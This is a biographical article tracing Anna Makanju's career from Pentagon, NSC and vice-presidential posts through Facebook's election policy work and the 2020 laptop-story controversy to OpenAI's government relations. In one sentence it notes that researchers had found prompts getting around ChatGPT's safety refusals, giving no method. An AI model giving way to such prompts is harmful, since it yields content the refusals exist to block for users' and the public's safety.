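# Anna Makanju: career from US national security policy to OpenAI

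## Legal training and foreign policy work in the Obama administration, 2004–2017

Anna Makanju is an American lawyer who has worked on foreign policy for the US government and on public policy for technology companies. She spent eight years in the Obama administration, mostly on Europe and Russia, and then worked at SpaceX, Facebook and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In April 2026 she moved to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and makes charitable grants.

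The table below lists her posts. An asterisk marks a date that rests on one source. That source is Stanford Law School's 2025 alumni profile, *Anna Makanju*, for the company posts and an official document for each of the two government posts.

| Dates | Post | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Between 2004 and 2008 | Work at two international criminal courts, judicial clerkship, arbitration practice | Courts in The Hague, US Court of Appeals, Cleary Gottlieb |
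| 2008 election campaign | Field organizer | Obama for America |
| 2009 to at least June 2012* | Policy on the former Yugoslavia, then chief of staff for European and NATO policy | Department of Defense |
| Between June 2012 and June 2016 | Director for Russia | National Security Council |
| Between 2013 and June 2016 | Senior policy adviser to Ambassador Samantha Power | US Mission to the United Nations |
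| By June 2016*, until January 2017 | Special policy adviser for Europe and Eurasia | Office of the Vice President |
| From 2017* | Policy work on satellite internet | SpaceX |
| 2018* to 2021* | Policy on elections, then on content regulation | Facebook |
| From 2021* | Head of public policy | OpenAI |
| By 2023 | Vice president of global affairs | OpenAI |
| By September 2024 | Vice president of global impact | OpenAI |
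| From April 2026 | Move to the foundation | OpenAI Foundation |

The dates for Makanju's posts at the National Security Council and the UN mission are outer limits. Her biographies don't give dates for either post, and published accounts disagree on which came first.

### Law school, The Hague and the 2008 campaign

Makanju entered Western Washington University at 16 and earned a degree in linguistics and French. She turned to law because of what happened to her family afterwards. Her mother died of cancer at 42, after an insurer denied her treatment because of a preexisting condition. Makanju waited tables to support herself and a sister who struggled with addiction. She told Stanford Law School that it would have been "really helpful to be able to engage with the legal system myself".

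Makanju first focused on US criminal law at Stanford, hoping to help young people in prison. Coursework on genocide then drew her to international law. The International Criminal Court, a permanent court for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, had opened in 2002, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was trying a former head of state, Slobodan Milošević. Makanju has recalled that governments seemed at the time to be coming to agree that even national leaders should answer for their crimes, and she wanted to help build a system to hold them accountable.

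She received her law degree in 2004 and worked at both courts. She then clerked for Judge Theodore McKee of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, according to *About Anna Makanju*, a page from the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships, which had supported her as a student. A clerk researches the judge's cases and helps draft opinions. She next joined the international arbitration group of the law firm Cleary Gottlieb Steen & Hamilton. Arbitration lawyers represent companies and states that have agreed to settle a cross-border dispute before a private panel instead of a national court.

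Makanju left the firm and spent five months as an organizer for Obama's first presidential campaign. Her mother's death again influenced her decision, because Obama had promised to make insurers cover people with preexisting conditions. After the election, the new administration invited her to the Pentagon to work on the states of the former Yugoslavia, the region whose war crimes she had dealt with in The Hague.

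### The Pentagon

The Pentagon's policy office consists largely of civilians who write the defense secretary's positions on foreign countries, prepare meetings with other defense ministries and argue the department's case to the rest of the government. The office had a full agenda in the Balkans, which Alexander Vershbow, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for the region, described to the Senate in *Testimony of Alexander Vershbow*. NATO was reducing its peacekeeping force in Kosovo in stages. Each stage needed a recommendation from the force's commander and the approval of the North Atlantic Council, where all the allies sit. It also depended on whether Kosovo's government, with help from an EU mission, could take over keeping order. Croatia and Albania had recently joined the alliance, and Macedonia was still waiting to join.

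An official with Makanju's portfolio would have helped prepare the US position on such decisions, but no published source connects her with a particular one.

After working on one region, Makanju was promoted to chief of staff for European and NATO policy and began running an office. A chief of staff in a policy office assigns work, checks papers before they reach the senior official, and tracks requests from the secretary's office and the White House. The job involves less policy writing, but the chief of staff sees nearly all of it.

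The official record for this period does not fully match her biographies. The US Government Printing Office's Plum Book (GPO, 2012), a directory of federal posts that an administration may fill without open competition, lists "Anna A. Makanju" as special assistant to the assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs, then Derek Chollet. The entry puts her in Schedule C, a class of political appointment for confidential and policy work, at GS-15, the top grade of the general federal pay scale. The data are current as of 30 June 2012, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *2012 Plum Book Dataset* (2016).

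The same directory has a "Chief of Staff" row just below that of James Townsend, the deputy assistant secretary for Europe and NATO, and it belongs to an unnamed career official. Makanju may therefore have been chief of staff before or after June 2012, or she may have done the job under another formal title, which is common in federal offices. Her entry has "3 Years" in the tenure column and no expiry date, so it doesn't show when she started or left. It does show that she was still at the Pentagon three years into the administration.

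### The National Security Council and the UN mission

The National Security Council (NSC) is the White House body that coordinates US foreign and defence policy. Makanju was a director on its staff, where each director handles one country or subject, and she handled Russia. Directors spend most of their time on the interagency process, the meetings and papers through which US departments and the White House agree on a common policy.

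When the question is whether to impose a new sanction, the director collects the views of the State, Defense and Treasury departments and the intelligence agencies, then drafts a paper setting out the options and where the departments disagree. Officials of roughly assistant secretary rank meet to narrow those differences. Whatever they cannot settle goes to the Deputies Committee, made up of the second-ranking officials of each department, then to the cabinet secretaries on the Principals Committee, and finally to the president. The director also prepares the president's calls and meetings with the country in question. Directors cannot give departments orders, but they have influence because they frame the choices and know early who will object.

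Makanju was senior policy adviser to Samantha Power, the US ambassador to the United Nations, at the US mission in New York. The mission is part of the State Department, but Power was also a member of Obama's cabinet, according to Wellesley College's *Samantha Power*, and so helped make policy as well as defend it. An adviser in that position has to prepare the ambassador for debates in Washington and then help turn the outcome into speeches, votes and draft resolutions. Ukraine took up much of the mission's time. In *Remarks by Ambassador Samantha Power at the October Palace in Kyiv, Ukraine*, Power counted 33 Security Council meetings on the crisis there since February 2014, many more than on any other crisis in that period. The specific issues Makanju handled in New York are undocumented.

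Stanford Law School puts Makanju's NSC post before her United Nations post, and the Soros Fellowships page puts the UN post directly before the one with Vice President Joe Biden. Wilson Center's *Anna Makanju* and Atlantic Council's *Anna Makanju* appear to list the posts in reverse order, which gives the same sequence. These two biographies are worded almost identically and probably derive from one text that Makanju supplied, so their agreement adds little evidence. In other published summaries, she went from the Pentagon to the UN mission and only later to the NSC.

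Official documents narrow down the order of Makanju's posts but do not settle it. She was at the Pentagon in June 2012 and on Biden's staff by 3 June 2016, so her NSC and UN posts both fall within those four years. Power became ambassador in 2013, so the UN post cannot have started before then. The email that proves the 2016 date, released by the government as the U.S. Department of State's *Loan Guarantee* (2021), also contains a small clue. Its address lines list Makanju twice, once with the suffix of the vice president's office and once without it, among State Department officials. The entry without the suffix could be a leftover address from the UN mission, which would fit a move straight from New York to Biden's staff. On balance, she more likely worked at the NSC first, then at the UN, and then for the vice president.

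The order of her posts affects what a reader can infer about her work after Russia seized Crimea in early 2014. If Makanju had already left the NSC for New York, she first dealt with the war as a Security Council matter. If she came to the NSC later, she was the White House's Russia director while the United States was widening its sanctions.

### Adviser to the vice president

Biden had his own small national security staff, which Colin Kahl headed from August 2014. Makanju was its special policy adviser for Europe and Eurasia, though the Obama Foundation's *Anna Makanju* gives her title as "senior policy advisor". Such an adviser attends interagency meetings for the vice president, who can then object before a decision is final. The adviser also drafts briefing papers and talking points, and often listens to calls with foreign leaders.

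Much of the work is more routine. In September 2019, Jennifer Williams, who held the comparable post under Vice President Mike Pence, set the time of a meeting with Ukraine's foreign minister through the US embassy in Kyiv, according to emails published by American Oversight, a watchdog group.

It is uncertain when Makanju started in the vice president's office. Michael Carpenter had been both the NSC's Russia director and a foreign policy adviser to Biden before moving to the Pentagon in 2015, according to a Council on Foreign Relations biography. She may have taken over Carpenter's work for Biden that year, but the earliest official record of her in the office is the June 2016 email.

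Stanford Law School mentions two subjects from this post, the Cyprus peace process and the war in Ukraine. Turkish troops took the northern third of Cyprus in 1974, after a coup aimed at union with Greece, and the island has remained divided. Hürriyet Daily News' *Biden urges Cyprus leaders to resume talks* reports that UN-brokered negotiations began in May 2015 between Nicos Anastasiades, the president of the Republic of Cyprus, and Mustafa Akıncı, the Turkish Cypriot leader. The proposed settlement was a bizonal, bicommunal federation, a single state with two largely self-governing regions, one for each community.

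Biden did not take part in these talks but encouraged the two leaders from outside, generally by phoning both so that neither could suspect the other of a private understanding with Washington. In May 2016 he urged them to resume their meetings, and on 23 November he pressed them to keep negotiating, according to The White House's *Readout of Vice President Biden’s Calls with President of the Republic* (2016). He called both again from his plane in the administration's last days, as The White House's *Readouts of Vice President Biden's Foreign Leader Calls Aboard Air Force Two* (2017) records, and on the same flight spoke to Kosovo's leader about relations with Serbia. Preparing such calls would have been ordinary work for the Europe adviser, but the official summaries name no staff, and Makanju's advice on Cyprus is not public. The negotiations collapsed in July 2017, after she had left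 government.

Biden spent far more time on Ukraine. During the administration's last three years, he made five trips there and held at least 70 phone calls with Ukrainian leaders, according to a Washington Post report that the Anchorage Daily News also ran as *Inside Biden’s brawling efforts to reform Ukraine* (2019). Most of the calls were with President Petro Poroshenko. Biden pressed him to fight corruption and to get along with Prime Minister Arseniy Yatsenyuk, a political rival.

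### The $1 billion loan guarantee

In December 2015 Biden told Poroshenko that Ukraine would not get a $1 billion loan guarantee unless the prosecutor general, Viktor Shokin, lost his job. Under a loan guarantee, the US government promises to repay the lenders if the borrower doesn't. This lets a country with poor credit borrow at a much lower interest rate, and it costs the US little unless the borrower defaults. The episode is unusually well documented because it later became an issue in President Donald Trump's first impeachment.

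The policy behind the demand predated the trip. European governments, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank were offering Ukraine money on condition that it reduce corruption. Shokin took office in early 2015, and by the autumn US officials regarded him as the main obstacle. In September the US ambassador in Kyiv, Geoffrey Pyatt, publicly criticised Shokin's office for thwarting a British money-laundering investigation, according to Bangor Daily News' *A quick guide to Trump’s false claims about Ukraine and the Bidens* (2019). In October Victoria Nuland, the assistant secretary of state for Europe, told Congress that the prosecutor's office had to get rid of its "dirty personnel". Diplomats seldom speak that way about a friendly government without clearance from Washington, so these statements are good evidence that the departments already agreed on the aim when Biden set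 out.

Using the loan guarantee as leverage was a separate decision, and accounts of it differ. The Post reported that Biden's advisers had written two versions of his speech to Ukraine's parliament. In one, he would announce the guarantee on condition that Shokin left office, and in the other he would concentrate on corruption. Shortly before the speech, Biden and his aides strengthened the passages on corruption. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here is what Joe Biden actually did in Ukraine*, Biden decided earlier, on the flight to Kyiv. It reports that he had planned to announce the guarantee but changed his mind because Poroshenko was slow to build anti-corruption institutions, and that he and his staff then removed it from the speech. Biden gave himself a larger role in January 2018 remarks reproduced in PolitiFact's *Fact-checking Joe Biden, Hunter Biden, and Ukraine*, recalling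 that he had persuaded his own team that the United States should offer loan guarantees at all.

These versions are compatible on the main point, that the guarantee was ready and Biden withheld the announcement to get a dismissal US officials already wanted. They do not establish whether any interagency meeting had approved linking the guarantee to the dismissal before the plane took off, though the two drafts suggest that the staff had at least prepared for it. Most of the detail comes from former Biden aides who spoke in 2019, while he was running for president, and had reason to make the process look orderly.

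Poroshenko held out for more than three months before removing Shokin in March 2016. Biden telephoned him four times in the last eight days to repeat the US position. The two governments signed the guarantee on 3 June. Pyatt sent the news that day to a long list of officials at the State, Treasury and Commerce departments, the White House budget office and the NSC staff, among others, and Nuland answered "Hurray".

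The later dispute was about Biden's motive. His son Hunter had joined the board of Burisma, a Ukrainian gas company, in 2014, and the Post's reporters noted that the appointment looked like a conflict of interest even then. In a 2019 affidavit, Shokin asserted that Biden wanted him removed because of that connection, but he offered no evidence. Pyatt had accused Shokin's office of obstructing a British investigation of Burisma's owner, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Shokin was a threat to the company. Poroshenko told the Los Angeles Times that the IMF's conditions also included a new prosecutor general, and that Burisma and Hunter Biden never came up in his talks with the vice president. The Democratic minority on the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2020) reported that every witness in the Republican chairmen's inquiry had denied that Biden altered US policy for his son's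 benefit. The minority had a political interest in defending Biden, who was then a presidential candidate, but the witnesses included Trump appointees.

Makanju's part is much harder to establish. Neither newspaper's account mentions her. Kahl, Carpenter and Jake Sullivan, Kahl's predecessor, spoke on the record, and other aides spoke anonymously. Nothing published shows that Makanju travelled to Kyiv in December 2015, worked on the speech or advised for or against the condition, and no official document shows her on Biden's staff that early. Pyatt's email shows only that she held the post by the following June, when she and dozens of colleagues received news of the signing.

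The only statement attributed to her on the subject is second-hand. The Western Journal's *Biden's Former Ukraine Adviser Now Works on 'Content Regulation,' 'Election Integrity'*, a hostile 2020 commentary on her later job at Facebook, quotes a sentence from a 2019 Washington Post article. According to the Post, Makanju was Biden's senior policy adviser for Ukraine at the time, listened to his calls with Poroshenko, and said that publishing the transcripts would only strengthen the case that Biden had acted properly.

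The quotation is plausible, since listening to such calls was part of the job, and the commentary's author had no motive to invent a line that favoured Biden. If it is accurate, Makanju knew directly what Biden said to Poroshenko, at least on the calls she heard. But she was still a former aide judging her former employer, and the quotation concerns the calls, not the December 2015 decision to withhold the guarantee.

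## Policy work at SpaceX and Facebook, 2017–2021

When the Obama administration ended, Makanju wanted another field where her work would have an effect and chose technology, according to Stanford Law School.

### SpaceX, Princeton and the Atlantic Council

Makanju first worked on policy for SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX was preparing Starlink, which provides internet access through large numbers of satellites in low orbit. In 2017, Starlink was still at the stage of plans and licence applications and had no customers. SpaceX launched the first two test satellites in February 2018 and opened the service to the public in late 2020.

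Her task was to expand global access to Starlink, and that depends heavily on permits. A satellite passes over many countries, but its operator can legally sell service only where the national government allows it. The operator's home government first registers the radio frequencies with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that helps keep satellites from interfering with one another. The company then asks each country's regulator for permission to transmit there and to sell the dishes that customers install. It often needs another licence for ground stations, which connect the satellites to the rest of the internet.

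Governments may hesitate because a state telephone company doesn't want the competition, or because traffic that bypasses national networks is harder to monitor or block. Negotiating over such objections resembles the work Makanju had done in government, but the countries and regulators she dealt with are undocumented. Her Atlantic Council biography mentions only consulting for an unnamed "leading company focused on space technologies". If that was SpaceX, as seems likely, she was probably a consultant, not an employee.

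Makanju also taught at Princeton University's school of public and international affairs. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, made her a nonresident senior fellow in its Transatlantic Security Initiative.

### Two policy jobs at Facebook

Makanju joined Facebook in 2018, when the company was expanding its election work after Russian operatives used the platform to reach American voters in 2016. She was public policy manager for global elections and then global policy manager for content regulation, according to the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships. Public policy staff at a platform deal with governments and regulators, and advise colleagues on how a product or rule will work in a particular country.

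Akua Gyekye held a similar post for African elections. *Supporting Elections Across Africa* (Gyekye, 2020) describes Facebook's work there as covering misinformation, voter suppression, election interference, civic engagement and political advertising.

Several departments shared responsibility for this work. Facebook's *Q&A on Upcoming US and Brazil Elections* (2018) introduces four speakers at a press briefing, none of them Makanju: the director of elections and civic engagement, a member of the team behind News Feed (the ranked list of posts each user sees), the head of global politics and government outreach, and a policy manager from Brazil.

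The outreach head was Katie Harbath. Her biography in *Facebook's work to protect elections around the world* lists her later title as public policy director for global elections. She led a 30-person team responsible for managing elections, according to the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Katie Harbath*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Katie Harbath* credits her with managing election strategy across the company. The titles suggest Makanju was junior to Harbath and may have reported to her.

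In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee that December, Facebook (2020) described who made which decisions about content. More than 80 outside fact-checking organizations rated news stories, and Facebook reduced the reach of those they rated false. Content reviewers applied the company's rules to individual posts. Users could often ask for a second review, and an independent Oversight Board made binding rulings in some of the hardest cases.

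An elections policy manager was more likely to influence the rules themselves. Facebook generally exempted politicians' own statements from fact-checking, but it removed any post, including a politician's, that misled people about how or when to vote. For Myanmar's 2020 election, it widened its rules to cover rumours that could suppress the vote, and took down posts falsely claiming that a candidate could not run because they were not a citizen. Writing a rule like that requires contacts in the country and knowledge of its election law.

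The content regulation job dealt with the laws that governments write for platforms, not with deciding which posts to remove. The main American law is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post and over good-faith decisions to remove it. Facebook told the senators that it supported "thoughtful reform" of the law. Makanju's part in forming that position is undocumented.

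It is also unclear when she changed jobs. The Atlantic Council biography, which says she "leads efforts to ensure election integrity", appears to be the older one, because it calls Princeton's school by a name the university dropped in June 2020. The Wilson Center biography uses the new name and says she works on "tech regulation". The Western Journal mentioned both subjects in its 2020 headline. Makanju may therefore have left elections work before October 2020, in which case her critics in the dispute that followed were quoting an outdated biography.

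### The New York Post story and the Senate hearing

On 14 October 2020, less than three weeks before the presidential election, the New York Post published material from a laptop attributed to Hunter Biden. The newspaper reported that he had introduced his father, then vice president, to an executive of the Ukrainian gas company Burisma. That morning Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, wrote on Twitter that the story was eligible for fact-checking and that Facebook was reducing its distribution in the meantime. He later described this as part of the company's standard process against misinformation. Facebook users could still share the article, while Twitter blocked links to it.

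The following week, the Washington Examiner's *Facebook expert in charge of election integrity formerly worked as policy adviser* described both Makanju's job at Facebook and her earlier work for Joe Biden on Ukraine. It also cited another remark she made to the Washington Post in 2019, that Burisma never came up in Biden's calls with Ukrainian leaders because the company was "just not significant enough".

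The Examiner added that Facebook had worked with the Atlantic Council on election security in 2018. That partnership was with the council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, a different programme from Makanju's, so it provides little information about her.

TheBlaze also linked the scrutiny of Makanju to Facebook's decision, but said the story was about a Chinese energy company. The New York Post article that Facebook limited on 14 October was about Ukraine, which was much closer to her former work. The Post published a separate article on China.

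The matter reached the Senate on 28 October, when the Commerce Committee questioned the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter about Section 230. Its Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, complained that Facebook and Twitter had not restricted reporting on President Trump's leaked tax returns, according to the hearing record, *Does Section 230's Sweeping Immunity Enable Big Tech Bad Behavior?* (2023).

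Senator John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, then said he understood that the person "in charge of election integrity and security" at Facebook was a former Biden staffer. He asked whether anyone close to Trump had the same role. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, replied that he was "not aware" of such a person and that the company could follow up.

Thune did not name Makanju in the question. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg 'not aware' that Facebook election integrity official worked for Biden* (2020) made the connection through her Atlantic Council biography. Facebook did not immediately respond to inquiries from Fox Business or the Examiner. The summary of the day from Thune's office, *Thune Presses Big Tech Leaders on Consumer Transparency and Accountability* (2020), covered political bias in general and did not mention a former Biden staffer.

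Thune's description of the job was probably wrong. Harbath held the more senior elections post, and she had previously worked for the Republican National Committee and the party's Senate campaign organization. Zuckerberg told another senator at the hearing that he spent "a meaningful amount of time" on content policy and enforcement, so he would probably have known whoever ran election integrity, but he could easily have not known a policy manager's previous employer.

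### The conflict-of-interest argument

Makanju's critics nevertheless had a reasonable concern. She had advised Biden on Ukraine and publicly played down Burisma's importance in his dealings there. The New York Post's allegations could have reflected badly on him and on work she had been part of. Judges and many public officials step aside in such cases, even when they believe they can be fair, because other people need to trust the result. Anyone who read that she led Facebook's election integrity efforts could fairly ask whether she had stayed out of this decision.

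That is an apparent conflict of interest. Showing that she acted on it would require evidence that she took part in the decision, such as a message or an approval, and the Examiner offered none.

Three complaints to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, alleged that Facebook's fact-checking and its handling of the New York Post story were in effect an illegal contribution to Biden's campaign. In August 2021 the commission found "no reason to believe" that the company had made one. The commission's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2021) explains that an action counts as a contribution only if its purpose is to influence a federal election, and that one taken for commercial reasons does not qualify even if a candidate benefits. The commission accepted that Facebook limited misinformation to protect its business, partly because the company had also fact-checked false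 claims about Trump and about COVID-19.

The commission also found no basis to conclude that Facebook had coordinated with the campaign. The complainants had pointed to Jessica Hertz, a Facebook lawyer who had previously worked for Vice President Biden and later joined his transition team. The commission's discussion of coordination does not mention Makanju. The ruling is limited evidence about her either way, because the commission relied on the complaints and the replies and did not investigate which employees had limited the story.

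Zuckerberg discussed the laptop story in an August 2024 letter to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. The letter, covered in *Zuckerberg blasts Biden administration for pressuring Meta to censor COVID content* (Pringle, 2024), mainly concerned White House pressure during the pandemic. Zuckerberg (2024) wrote that the FBI had warned Facebook about a possible Russian disinformation operation involving the Biden family and Burisma. The company therefore demoted the laptop story while it waited for fact-checkers. He acknowledged that the reporting was not Russian disinformation and that "we shouldn't have demoted the story". Facebook had since stopped demoting posts in the United States while fact-checks were pending. He did not attribute the decision to any particular employee.

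### How Facebook made the decision

The most detailed account is the House Judiciary Committee's *Election Interference*, which the committee's Republican majority released six days before the 2024 presidential election. Its conclusions are partisan, but it quotes extensively from internal messages the committee obtained from Facebook.

Those messages show that Facebook's staff had expected such a story. US agencies had warned the platforms about a Russian "hack-and-leak" operation, in which hackers steal documents and release them to damage a candidate. By September 2020 Facebook employees were passing on warnings that mentioned Burisma. In early October Zuckerberg supported a new rule allowing the company to remove leaked material if it was part of a foreign government's influence operation.

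At 8:37 on the morning of 14 October, an employee wrote that the New York Post's story was "pretty much exactly what we pregamed". Two hours later, decision-makers on the Trust and Safety team, which enforces Facebook's rules, were manually sending it to fact-checkers and reducing its reach. The company's usual process for identifying suspect posts was largely automated. They cut the story's distribution by 50% for seven days.

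Stone's reference to a standard process was therefore incomplete. Joel Kaplan, the vice president of global public policy, privately called the handling of the story "outrageous" and pointed out that the demotion had not been automatic.

Facebook had no evidence of a hack, so it used its misinformation rules instead of the new rule on leaks. The FBI declined to comment at a scheduled meeting that day, but an FBI official separately confirmed that the bureau had the laptop. On 15 October an agent told Facebook there was no current evidence of foreign involvement, but the demotion stayed in place.

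Nick Clegg, then vice president of global affairs, had written to Kaplan that reversing the demotion would "create more headaches than it's worth". He also noted that the company's decisions on the story could affect how a Biden administration viewed the company. Clegg later testified that Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, wanted to keep the demotion for the full week and that Zuckerberg largely deferred to him. The committee's staff concluded that Facebook had kept limiting the story out of concern for its relations with Biden. Clegg's messages make that a plausible motive for keeping the demotion, but they do not explain why the Trust and Safety team had already imposed it.

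The report's narrative does not name Makanju, but this does not rule her out, because it refers to most staff below the top executives only as employees or personnel. Policy staff sometimes attended the FBI briefings, and unnamed employees argued on 14 October about whether Hunter Biden was a public figure. Someone in her position could have joined that discussion, and her knowledge of Ukraine would have been an obvious reason to consult her. But the committee was trying to show that Facebook had favoured Biden, so it had good reason to highlight a contribution from his former Ukraine adviser if it had found one.

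These accounts contain no evidence that Makanju helped decide to limit the story or that anyone asked for her advice. The House report also does not state whether Facebook required former political staff to stay out of decisions about the people they had worked for. Makanju left Facebook for OpenAI in 2021.

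## Representing OpenAI to governments, 2021–2024

Makanju joined OpenAI in 2021 as head of public policy, in September according to BusinessDay. Few people outside the technology industry knew the company then. It had offered GPT-3, a model that writes text, to software developers since 2020, and would not release ChatGPT for more than a year.

She later became vice president of global affairs, OpenAI's name for its dealings with governments, regulators and international bodies. The date of the promotion is uncertain, but she had the title by September 2023, when TIME (2023) announced its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI. The full list, printed in the Daily Tribune, includes her among the "Shapers", along with Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's AI taskforce, and Jack Clark, head of policy at the rival company Anthropic. The Obama Foundation describes her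 as leading OpenAI's policy and engagement strategy. A head of public policy does much the same, so her work may not have changed much with the promotion.

Makanju had to explain an unfamiliar technology to officials and help OpenAI decide what rules it wanted before they were written. In April 2021, the European Commission had proposed the AI Act, a general EU law on artificial intelligence. The proposal did not cover general-purpose systems, which can do many different tasks, and it required little of chatbots beyond transparency (Fortune, 2023). The United States had no comparable law. A policy head in that position has to find out what worries officials and get the company's researchers, lawyers and executives to agree on an answer, often while the product is still changing.

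### Briefings and demonstrations

In 2021 OpenAI sent its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to show lawmakers DALL-E, which makes images from written descriptions, according to the New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). The company had announced DALL-E that January, so Makanju may have inherited the practice of demonstrating its systems to lawmakers.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 greatly increased demand for such briefings, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, took over much of the explaining. In January 2023 he spoke to members of Congress at a breakfast organized by the Aspen Institute, where he answered questions and previewed GPT-4, which OpenAI released two months later. The breakfast was off the record, an arrangement that lets politicians ask basic questions without embarrassment but also keeps the public from learning what a company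 has told them.

In *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*, a profile of Makanju's successor, Lapowsky writes that Makanju was largely responsible for leading this "educational road show and charm offensive".

Officials learned from the demonstrations what the systems could do, but OpenAI chose what to show them. On 31 March 2023 OpenAI staff presented ChatGPT's safety features to the European Commission and explained that instructions could make the model refuse, for example, to describe how to create dangerous substances. Perrigo (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that researchers had already found prompts that got around such refusals.

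### The dinner, the hearing and the tour

On 15 May 2023 Altman had dinner with about 60 members of Congress, who questioned him for more than two hours. Representative Anna Eshoo, co-chair of the AI Caucus, told Axios afterwards that he was "so forthcoming" and that nothing about him was menacing.

The next morning Altman testified for the first time before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, with Makanju sitting behind him. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened with a recording of his cloned voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. Senators from both parties said they had acted too late on social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. Altman agreed that AI needed rules but said it "is not social media" and required a different response.

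The tone was unusually warm. Executives at Facebook, Makanju's former employer, were used to hostile hearings, but Altman had "charmed the socks off Congress", in the words of Brian Fung of CNN. The dinner probably helped, since many lawmakers had already talked with him privately at length. He was also due to brief House members later that day.

Altman then toured national capitals and other major cities. He had planned to visit six continents (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*). He met heads of government, spoke to sold-out halls and repeatedly called for global regulation. In London he told reporters that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He soon withdrew the warning and said the company had no plans to leave.

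### What Altman proposed, and what he said two years later

In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) worded his central proposal cautiously, asking the government to "consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing AI models above a certain level of capability. Licensing requires a company to get permission before it goes ahead, while registration can be much lighter because the company may only have to inform the government. He did not choose between them or say where the capability threshold should be.

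Altman also called it vital that companies working on the most powerful models test them before release, use outside testers as well as their own, and publish the results. Under his plan, a broad group of experts and organizations would write safety standards and update them as the technology changed. He also wanted governments to consider how to apply licensing globally and whether an intergovernmental body should oversee AI.

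When Senator Lindsey Graham questioned him, Altman said that the United States should create an agency with the power to grant licences and take them away, though his written statement had not called for a new agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, opposed a new agency and said that licences should "potentially" be required for some types of AI. She wanted to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

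Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time for a Commerce Committee hearing about competition with China. He said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*. Senators also asked about a milder idea, having the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set standards for AI. He replied that this could be helpful but he didn't think it was needed. In his written testimony, he pressed for more chips, energy and supercomputers.

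This was a substantial reversal. In 2023 Altman had treated testing before release as a duty the government should ensure companies met, and had praised NIST's work on managing AI risks. By 2025 he rejected mandatory vetting and saw little need for official standards. He still supported "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", and had warned against heavy-handed rules even in 2023, so his general attitude changed less than his specific proposals. The politics had also changed, as President Trump was back in office and wanted to remove obstacles to AI development. Fortune (2025) described the senators Altman faced as "largely friendly and deferential".

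Makanju no longer led OpenAI's policy work by then, because Chris Lehane had replaced her in 2024. Her part in the original proposal is uncertain. Lapowsky credits her with the outreach and says she was at the hearing, but does not say who drafted the licensing plan.

Altman has since returned to emphasizing government scrutiny. In September 2026 he said that working closely with the AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Such cooperation falls well short of asking permission to release a model.

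### Makanju's own statements

Much of what Makanju said publicly in 2023 explained other people's views. She told the New York Times that June that Altman had long believed in engaging early with regulators. She also said that OpenAI's charter, its 2018 mission statement, had promised to put safety first, which implied a role for regulators. That was a generous reading, because the charter commits OpenAI to cooperating with "other research and policy institutions", which a company can do while still opposing a particular law.

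Fast Company profiled Makanju in September 2023. According to an Atlantic Council notice, *Makanju featured in Fast Company on generative AI technology* (2023), she had promoted the benefits of generative AI and its possible uses in public policy while working with government institutions to reduce the risks. This describes her job as a company representative at least as much as her personal philosophy.

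In a 2025 interview with Stanford Law School, Makanju said she "absolutely" believed that AI would transform everyone's life within a decade, and acknowledged that many people thought the laboratories were exaggerating. She said good results would not come automatically and that "we have to craft the environment to ensure" them. She considered it her responsibility to make the benefits widespread.

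Similar themes appear in *AI Is Moving Faster Than Governments Can Think*, an undated interview on the podcast I've Got Questions with Sinead Bovell, which gives her title as vice president of global affairs. The interview's chapter headings include the problem of policymakers who don't use AI, the need for governments to act before a crisis, and why emerging economies are more optimistic about the technology. The programme wrote the headings, so they are only a rough guide to her views.

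None of these remarks commits Makanju personally to a licensing regime or to a particular international body. Those proposals were Altman's.

### The Davos interview and military work

On 16 January 2024, Makanju and Altman gave an interview at Bloomberg House in Davos during the World Economic Forum. Makanju said that OpenAI was developing open-source cybersecurity software with the US Defense Department, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). The work was part of the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI had held initial talks with the US government about preventing suicide among veterans, while Stars and Stripes (2024) described this as an existing partnership with the Pentagon.

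The interview drew attention because OpenAI had just changed its usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with its models. Until at least 10 January, the policy had banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed weapons development and "military and warfare" as examples, according to NBC San Diego. The new version dropped the military reference but still prohibited users from harming people or developing weapons. OpenAI did not publicly announce the change.

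Makanju told PYMNTS that the old policy had been "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", so many people had assumed it ruled out projects they considered consistent with OpenAI's aims. The Washington Times (2024) gave a similar but less favourable explanation, that OpenAI had rewritten its rules, amid confusion about whether its Pentagon projects broke them, so that the work could proceed. DARPA had announced the cyber challenge in 2023, while the ban was still in force.

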